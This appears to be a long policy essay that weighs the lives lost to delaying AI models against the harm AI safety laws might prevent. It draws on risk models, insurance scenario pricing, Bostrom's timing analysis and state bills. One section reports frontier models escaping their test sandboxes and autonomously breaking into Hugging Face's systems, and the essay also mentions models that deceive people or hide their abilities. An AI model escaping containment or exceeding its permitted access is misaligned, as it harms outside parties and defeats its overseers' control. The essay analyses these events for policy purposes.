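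Other results point to a modest effect. With AI, 68.8 per cent of participants grew human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

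The main result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The work was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But the result could be too reassuring today, because the models date from mid-2025 and the users were beginners who often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

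The trial still helps show why a ratio alone can mislead. Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 10 in 100,000. If AI multiplies it by 1.4, the chance rises to 14 in 100,000. Even if every attacker used a model, AI's help would account for only 4 of those 14, so a rule that removed all of that help would cut the risk by 29 per cent. At a ratio of 2.62, the chance would be about 26 in 100,000, and the same rule could cut it by 62 per cent. These figures assume that AI doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which a trial with recruited volunteers can't test.

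### A test that reached outsiders

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company autonomously.

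OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its technical report acknowledged that models had been exploiting security flaws and escaping test environments before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models also reached other companies' systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

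After these incidents, a developer can no longer assume that a dangerous ability stays harmless until release, because a failed test may affect people who never agreed to take part. But the breach killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It is evidence that models can escape and attack others, but much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would become a catastrophe.

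Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official at California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act covers certain failures only if they cause death or injury, and it excludes some behaviour during evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and gave outside investigators access, but the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

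Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose SB 53 over the stricter SB 1047. A duty to report the break-in afterwards would not have prevented it, but a duty to report the earlier escapes might have, if someone at the company or the state had then insisted on tighter controls.

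OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This duty would address the July failure, so there is a stronger case that it would reduce risk than there is for a duty to publish a plan. It would do so only if staff acted on the warnings.

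### Putting a price on disasters that have never happened

Insurers usually estimate losses by multiplying how often something happens by its average cost. If a company's warehouses have had six fires in three years, or two a year, at an average cost of $2 million, the expected loss is $4 million a year. The same method gives zero for AI catastrophes because none has happened yet. But a lack of past losses doesn't mean there is no risk, and insurers would still charge to cover a new warehouse that has never had a fire.

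*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this problem. It divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. In the proposed process, people write detailed stories to identify disasters in the last group, and insurance specialists then estimate each one's probability and cost.

Carpenter and colleagues borrowed the idea of using detailed scenarios from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind. Although no such attack has occurred, these details let an insurer look up which of its customers' buildings are downwind. Losses from "a terrorist attack somewhere in America" would be much harder to estimate. The Treasury mainly asks about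 the loss, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability.

One way to estimate this harm is for an agency to write a scenario and underwriters to price it. The agency then publishes both and starts on another. Suppose the underwriters put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on ports at 1 in 200 a year, with a loss of $4 billion, which gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. They put an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 50,000 a year, with a loss of $5 trillion, which adds $100 million. The total is $120 million a year, provided that the scenarios don't overlap and count the same event twice.

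Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of someone who doesn't write scenarios but notices some of the imagined risk. If *λ* is the yearly frequency of a disaster, *ξ* its average cost and *π* the chance that this person notices it, the error in the estimate is *(π − 1)λξ*. When *λξ* is $120 million a year and *π* is a quarter, the person counts only $30 million and underestimates the risk by $90 million a year.

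The weakness of the process is that nobody can check the estimates. A fire insurer soon learns from its claims if its estimates are too low, but an underwriter who prices a hypothetical epidemic may never find out. The paper assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so they make the result less certain but don't push it up or down. That assumption is generous, because people who read the same alarming articles may all err in the same direction. If the true chance of the epidemic were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss from the two scenarios would be $1.02 billion a year instead of $120 million.

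Exaggeration matters most when it triggers a rule. Carpenter and colleagues call an estimate "hyperanxious" if it greatly overstates the probability or cost of a disaster. They consider a regulator that delays or prohibits AI once the expected loss passes a set level. Suppose that level is $500 million a year and the correct probability of the epidemic is 1 in 50,000. A hyperanxious estimate of 1 in 5,000 would then stop a technology that the regulator should have allowed. Carpenter and colleagues find that such false alarms are more likely early in the process. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, someone who never took part may judge better.

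Carpenter and colleagues guard against overestimating a disaster's likelihood mainly by having different people write the scenarios and judge how likely they are. A writer's task is to invent a disaster that could happen, and a vivid story feels likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can ask where the attacker got the equipment and conclude that the chance is close to zero. This works only if they know enough to be sceptical for good reasons. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which an analyst who has worked through many scenarios becomes overconfident and forgets the disasters that nobody has imagined.

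The paper describes the process but doesn't use it to estimate AI risk, and it leaves out the benefits of AI. However, it suggests a good way to estimate *f*. Some stories have a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses a model to choose a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. If the developer watched for such requests, it could alert the authorities, who could then check laboratories before the attack.

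Underwriters could therefore estimate the expected losses from the same scenario with and without a particular rule. Suppose they put the chance of a $50 billion subway attack at 10 in 100,000 a year without a monitoring duty and 8 in 100,000 with it. The duty would cut the probability by a fifth and prevent $1 million in expected losses a year. If they then assessed a duty to publish a safety plan and couldn't find a step in the scenario that it would change, they should count no benefit from that duty for this attack.

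### What the rules have changed so far

Nobody has yet measured how much any of these laws reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The available evidence is about whether the laws change how developers and the people watching them behave, which is easier to observe.

CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already did. Such laws therefore prevent harm mainly when a developer would otherwise have abandoned a practice, as developers sometimes do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 would allow such a change if the developer published it and its reasons.

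The act did make it easier for outsiders to turn a company's broken safety promise into a legal complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Without a published framework, the group could not have compared the release with OpenAI's promise. But the model was already on the market, so the episode isn't evidence that the act made it safer.

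The fine gives a developer little reason to change course. The maximum is $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer above the act's $500 million threshold. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 53 minutes.

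Suppose a safeguard costs a company $5 million and the state has a one-in-four chance of finding out if the company skips it. The expected fine is at most $250,000 for one violation, so a company that considered only the fine would skip the safeguard. It would install the safeguard if it expected a scandal to cost more than $20 million in lost business. The act may therefore work mainly through publicity, so its effect depends on what the public can see.

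Developers submit incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a public-records request, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. The state's first summary isn't due until 2027, and until then outside researchers can't use the reports to find out whether incidents are becoming rarer.

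Reports can also prevent harm indirectly. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, says legislators may lock in a bad policy if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. It presents the act as a way to gather the evidence they need. If better evidence led a state to adopt a monitoring rule one year sooner, and the rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, the reports would have reduced the risk by 2 in 10,000 for that one year. The reduction in every later year would be due to the monitoring rule. The reports would contribute less if the most informative incidents, such as the breach at Hugging Face, never had to appear in them.

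There is even less evidence about the other kinds of rule. Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so the act's benefits can't include the safer products that sometimes follow lawsuits in other industries. Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that their value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to examine. An auditor who can examine a model's behaviour but not the managers' decisions could miss why nobody acted on a warning.

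The federal government already tests AI models before release, though no law requires companies to take part. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Requiring these tests by law would add protection only if a company would otherwise refuse them, or if officials could act on a bad result.

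A power to stop a model could remove much more of the risk, because it can keep a dangerous model away from everyone, including its developer's staff. But the June order against Fable 5 may have prevented little, because in Anthropic's tests other models could find the same vulnerabilities. An order against the first model with a new dangerous ability would prevent more, at least until another developer or a thief made an equivalent available.

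## Weighing lost benefits against prevented harm

A rule that delays a useful model can still save lives overall if it makes a much deadlier event less likely. The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe at which the rule's expected benefit equals its expected cost:

*break-even risk reduction = lives lost to delay ÷ lives lost in the catastrophe*

Suppose, for illustration, that a model would save 10,000 lives a year and a rule delays it by three months, so that 2,500 people die whom it would have saved. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the rule must cut its probability by 0.25 percentage points to break even, for example from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill only 50 people, the rule would have to prevent 50 such events. With a delay of one week, the number of deaths from the delay falls to about 192, and the break-even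 reduction for the million-death catastrophe falls to about 0.02 percentage points.

### Which numbers decide the answer

The table keeps the model's benefit at 10,000 lives a year and varies everything else.

| Delay | Work other models can do | Lives lost to delay | Cut needed, 1 million deaths | Cut needed, 10,000 deaths | 50-death events to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | None | 2,500 | 0.25 points | 25 points | 50 |
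| Three months | Four-fifths | 500 | 0.05 points | 5 points | 10 |
| One week | None | 192 | 0.02 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 |
| One week | Four-fifths | 38 | 0.004 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 |

The size of the catastrophe affects the answer most because it has the widest range. Shortening three months to one week divides the answer by 13, while raising the number of deaths from 10,000 to a million divides it by 100.

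A rule also can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of the million-death catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a perfect rule prevents 1,000 expected deaths, which doesn't justify a three-month delay that results in 2,500 deaths. A one-week delay would be justified if the rule removed about a fifth of the risk.

Estimates of lost benefits and prevented harm must cover the same period. A single three-month delay might give the developer time to build a safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.05 points in each of the next five years, which would be just enough to justify the delay. But if the rule delays every new model by a week and the developer releases four a year, the public loses benefits to four weeks of delay every year.

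Counting lives gives every death the same weight, regardless of how many years each person loses. If the patients would have gained eight years each and the catastrophe's victims would lose 40, the three-month delay loses 20,000 years of life and the catastrophe 40 million, so the break-even reduction falls from 0.25 to 0.05 percentage points. To include property damage, the formula also needs a dollar value for each life. At $10 million per life, near the figures American agencies use, $1 billion in damage counts as 100 deaths.

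### Bostrom's case for launching early

The benefits lost by delaying AI are much larger if the technology could end ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human). He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

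Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

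*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it added one week, which would be a large achievement for an ordinary medical model, the limit would be about 0.05 per cent. No current frontier model would give its users 1,400 years of life, so the 97 per cent figure can't be used to judge a rule that delays a current model.

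Most of Bostrom's paper is about waiting. Safety work may lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. In his first timing model, the wait that gives the longest average life is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the risk of failure today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), and *m₁* the rate after it (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

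If the risk is 20 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, launch comes once the risk falls to about 18.6 per cent. At that point, the gain and loss from waiting another year balance across humanity, because the extra work would cut everyone's risk by about 2 percentage points but the delay would deprive about 2 per cent of people of the long life they could otherwise expect.

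When safety work progresses very slowly, the formula gives a shorter wait, because waiting achieves little. If that work removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone.

The simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates the harm of waiting. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would lose their chance to benefit during a wait of a year or two.

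### How the later models change the result

Bostrom then relaxes his assumptions. Valuing distant years less than near ones usually lengthens the best wait, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Risk aversion lengthens it. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. One table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* combines strong risk aversion with the other adjustments. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait becomes 1.9 years instead of eight months. For a 5 per cent risk, it is still best not to wait.

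In the model most useful for judging a law, safety work speeds up once the system exists. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can study the system itself and use it to help with the work, though progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. That supports a duty to test a finished system more than it supports slowing research. It also assumes that developers can study a dangerous system safely, which is in doubt because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

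Another version adds safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, one with a 20 per cent risk about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 73 per cent of the time. The tests therefore catch very dangerous systems but can't reliably separate fairly safe ones from somewhat dangerous ones. Even so, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than any fixed delay.

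The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old or someone with a fatal illness has little time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait further. If doctors found another way to slow ageing, everyone could wait longer.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later pause that they need. Regulation may slow useful applications by requiring paperwork that doesn't reduce risk. Developers may move to countries that supervise them less, or into military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips may keep improving during the pause, making AI progress more sudden when it ends. The pause may also become permanent.

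He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer spends some of its lead on safety. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must start before the risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, last long enough to keep later development below that ceiling, and end before the lead runs out. In one of its scenarios, the developer needs 35.5 months of safety work but has a lead of 12 months, so no such pause succeeds.

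A government could instead allow deployment only after a system meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but doubts that officials could write the standard precisely enough. He assigns no probabilities to these failures, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support a particular policy. Someone who cites his list against a catastrophic-harm provision still has to show which failure the provision would cause and how likely that failure is.

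### People who don't exist yet

In 2003 Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion by counting future people. He calculated that if humanity eventually settles other galaxies, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

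The two arguments are compatible. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, and he works out that balance in his 2026 paper. The policy conclusions differ because the 2003 argument also includes people who could exist in the future.

By the 2003 reasoning, delaying a billion-year future by three months is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as 1 in 4 billion. Almost any rule could pass that test, but a rule would fail if it raised the risk by the same amount, for instance by delaying a defence against an engineered plague. Nobody can estimate such small changes or even tell whether a rule would raise or lower the risk. The argument also applies only to extinction and similarly permanent losses. Humanity would survive a disaster that killed a million people, so a supporter of SB 53 can't use the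 astronomical numbers without showing that the act makes extinction less likely.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, objects to using Bostrom's 2003 argument against faster AI development, on the ground that he had in mind risks that would leave the galaxies empty, as an asteroid that killed everyone would. An AI that killed everyone might go on to fill the galaxies itself, and the size of the loss would then depend on whether the AI's existence had any value.

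### Objections to the 2026 paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has long written about AI risk and credits Bostrom as a major influence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them, and that it replaces people's preferences with a calculation of their welfare. He suggests that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would wonder about the sanity of anyone who asked. This is his guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's models provide no evidence against it.

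Readers argued over the same issue in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One complained that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the options can still help a patient who makes the final decision, and that he doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter. Another commenter doubted that most people care very much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a study in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not rate it as uniquely bad.

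Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Some of the horror comes from the deliberate killing, which an accident would not involve, but the comparison still shows that a decision based on average lifespan can leave out a great deal.

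### Precaution and the worst case

All of these calculations require a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. One response is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this principle forbids regulation as well as the technology. A new model might help a terrorist, but patients might die if a rule delays it, so the principle forbids both the release and the rule. People overlook this contradiction because they usually notice only one of the dangers.

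Sunstein thinks governments should sometimes guard against the worst case. The argument is strongest when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, when the worst outcome of one choice is much worse than that of the other, and when the precaution doesn't impose too great a burden or create a comparable danger. A duty to publish a safety plan easily meets the last condition, but a two-year licensing process might not, particularly if it delayed a model that could help stop a pandemic.

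In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2024) uses the worst-case approach to defend laws such as SB 1047. He was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. By his account, they hold that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without knowing exact probabilities.

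Tokson recommends maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, maximin doesn't support most of these laws. Suppose the worst outcome without a law is a million deaths. If the law makes that disaster less likely but still possible, the worst outcome with the law is the same million deaths plus 2,500 from delay, so under maximin, the law should be rejected. Maximin supports only a law that eliminates the worst case. Tokson needs the weaker claim that a meaningful cut in a catastrophic risk is worth a moderate sacrifice, which depends on how large the cut is.

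Tokson also argues that the risk can be estimated to some degree. An analyst can break the path to extinction into steps, look for precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate the overall risk. The precedents include AI that surpasses people at chess and many other tasks, systems that have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and species that have driven less capable ones extinct.

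The method is reasonable, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If the three steps have chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the combined chance is 0.6 per cent. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the combined chance could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 16 per cent. For a three-month delay and a million deaths, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be impossible at the low end of that range and easy at the high end.

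Tokson also cites a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave such an answer, depending on the wording. That is still a striking level of concern among people who know the technology, though they have no record of correct forecasts about extinction.

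Narayanan and Kapoor's point also counts against the public-cost objection, because if a guess about catastrophe is too weak to justify a rule, a guess about undiscovered medicines is a weak reason to oppose one. They avoid this problem only through their principle that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. Tokson's reply defeats the claim that uncertainty rules out regulation, but it doesn't answer the public-cost objection, because he accepts that a rule would be wrong if its uncertain costs exceeded its uncertain benefits.

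### When waiting is worth its price

Waiting before an irreversible step is more valuable if people can learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new model would cause a million deaths. Releasing it now would cause 10,000 deaths on average. Suppose also that testing it for three months would lead to 2,500 deaths by delaying its benefits. If the test always detects the danger, it prevents the 10,000 deaths and is well worth the delay. If it catches only one dangerous model in ten, it prevents 1,000 deaths on average and isn't worth the delay.

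The answer also depends on whether the developer can recall the model. If the developer could withdraw it early enough to prevent nine-tenths of the deaths, an immediate release would lead to 1,000 deaths on average, fewer than waiting for the perfect test would. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so waiting is much more valuable before an open release. The patients' deaths are also irreversible, so any argument based on irreversibility has to include them.

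Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this problem in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. Society gradually learns whether the danger is real. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption if a more powerful technology would also do more damage. Companies adopt too quickly when others bear some of the damage. Because the risks differ between industries, one rule for all of them generally can't produce the best result.

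That supports caution, but as Carpenter and colleagues point out, the best policy in the model depends on damage thresholds, and it is unclear how anyone would work those out before a disaster. Regulators of a new drug know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often it occurs, whereas regulators of AI may not know what to look for.

In a 2025 article, the economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that people learn by waiting. He argues that if society discovers harms mainly through use, faster adoption may reveal them sooner, especially if people can reverse that adoption. His argument has the same limit as the comparison with self-driving cars, because learning from use works for everyday mistakes but much less well for catastrophes.

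Some steps are irreversible even before release. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) treat research as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it. A law that applies only at release can't undo what a developer's staff, or a thief, already knows.

### Whom withholding an open model delays

A delay protects the public only if it holds back the people who would do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model useful for both attack and defence. If the developer keeps the weights private, others will eventually get an equivalent model by stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers or downloading a foreign rival. A hostile state may get one sooner than a small hospital's security team.

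In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43. After one year, attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having found one and defenders 50 per cent. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both groups' chances of having the model or a substitute to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 points for attackers and 50 for defenders, so withholding the model delayed defenders more.

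Commey stresses that this alone doesn't favour release. Opportunistic attackers, such as a teenager with a grudge, have few other ways to get the model, so nearly all the benefit they get from it comes from publication. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. Published weights can't be recalled. Determined attackers can remove the model's safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual ones.

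Commey compares four policies: keeping the model private, giving it to chosen defenders before everyone else, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few safeguards. Under his baseline assumptions, giving defenders early access does best and publishing with safeguards is a close second. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards does best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model private in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions he tests. Keeping the model private does best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations when he narrows the range, and in 32.3 per cent when he widens it.

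A head start is useful only if defenders act on it. In one example, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then gives defenders only an 11 per cent chance of being ready first. In that case, a law that delayed public release for a year would add very little security.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but commercial models refused to help because the material contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model they ran on their own computers. The episode shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but Commey notes that nobody measured how often this happens or how much GLM 5.2 helped.

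No one has measured the model's main inputs either, including how long each group takes to find a substitute. Still, the model shows why a legislator should ask about these inputs before requiring developers to keep weights private. If hostile states would have an equivalent within months, the main reason for the requirement would be to stop less capable attackers.

### Preventing a rescue

The break-even formula gives the same weight to a patient who dies for lack of a model and a commuter who dies in an attack. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so they might reject that equality. But holding back a lifeguard while a stranger drowns is worse than being a swimmer who stays on the beach, and perhaps close to killing.

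Andreessen's charge of murder depends on treating every delay like the second case, in which someone holds back the lifeguard. An official who orders a company to switch off a model that hospitals are using does resemble that person. A developer that withdraws its own model is in a different position because it is ending help it supplied itself. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that whether withdrawing aid counts as killing or letting die can depend on who supplied it. A disclosure law is even less like holding back the lifeguard, since it requires companies to report information and does not stop them from helping.

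Stopping a rescue can also be right. If the lifeguard is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers, a police officer may stop her even though the drowning man will die. Whether the officer is right to do so depends on how likely the boat is to hit someone and how many people are in the water, so the moral question can't be answered without the estimates.

For a government, the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them may favour the objector. If a terrorist uses a model to kill people, the state has at most failed to stop the terrorist. If the state blocks the model, the state itself has stopped the model from saving people. A legislator who thought deaths from blocking the model were twice as bad as deaths the state failed to prevent would double the break-even reduction from 0.25 to 0.5 points. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule have argued, in work on the death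 penalty, that this reasoning doesn't suit governments, because they always choose between policies and are responsible for the deaths under either. On their view, the two kinds of death count equally and the break-even reduction stays at 0.25 points.

### Accepting a risk for other people

A patient can agree to dangerous surgery because she bears the risk, but launching a dangerous model also endangers people who never agreed to it. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

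His standard is demanding, since no institution could hold such a vote, and it would be disproportionate for an ordinary frontier model. People routinely accept small risks from strangers. For example, every driver endangers pedestrians who never gave permission, and people accept this partly because most pedestrians also benefit from cars and lorries.

How the risk is spread may matter as well as its size. If a three-month delay causes 2,500 deaths among a million patients who are equally at risk, each patient faces a 1 in 400 chance of dying because of it. An added 0.25-percentage-point chance of a disaster that kills a million of the world's 8 billion people raises each person's risk by only about 1 in 3 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but anyone who decides by asking which individual has the most at stake will side with the patients. If the disaster were an attack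 that could only strike one city of a million people and would kill all of them, each resident would face the same 1 in 400 chance, and the patients' claim would be no stronger than the residents'.

A dying patient may be willing to take almost any risk for a new drug, but neither she nor a developer's board can accept a risk on behalf of a stranger in another country. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide for the people it represents, both those who would wait longer for a cure and those who might die in an attack. It has less authority to decide for people it doesn't represent, and a dangerous model or a delayed medicine would affect many of them.

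## Writing a rule that costs the public less

A rule can prevent more harm than it causes and still be a poor choice, because another version might give nearly the same protection while holding back fewer useful models. The last step in judging the objection is to compare the rule with other versions.

The two invented models used earlier to illustrate overdeterrence and underdeterrence each earn their developer $10 million and have $40 million in expected harm, from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $40 billion disaster. The first is worth releasing because it also brings outsiders $100 million. The second brings them only $20 million, so its expected harm exceeds its total benefit. A developer would withhold both models if it had to pay for all the harm, and release both if it paid for none.

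### The liability shield in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

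In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a short report on release day. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects like testing and security, and the developer could redact trade secrets. On a literal reading, a developer that stopped following its protocol the day after release would have kept its protection. A developer with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, though the bill did not require the models to do well in those tests.

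The shield would have removed liability for carelessness, the main threat that negligence law poses to a developer. It would also have made liability drop suddenly as the harm grew. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a filter, and an attacker uses its model to make a nerve agent. At $5 million for each death, the developer could owe $495 million if the attack killed 99 people, but it would owe nothing if the attack killed 100.

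OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people", as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. This is a mild form of the public-cost objection. The company also wanted states to adopt consistent rules that could become a national framework, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

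Anthropic opposed the bill and called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. But victims would have had to meet a demanding legal test. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically have to pay damages whatever their state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

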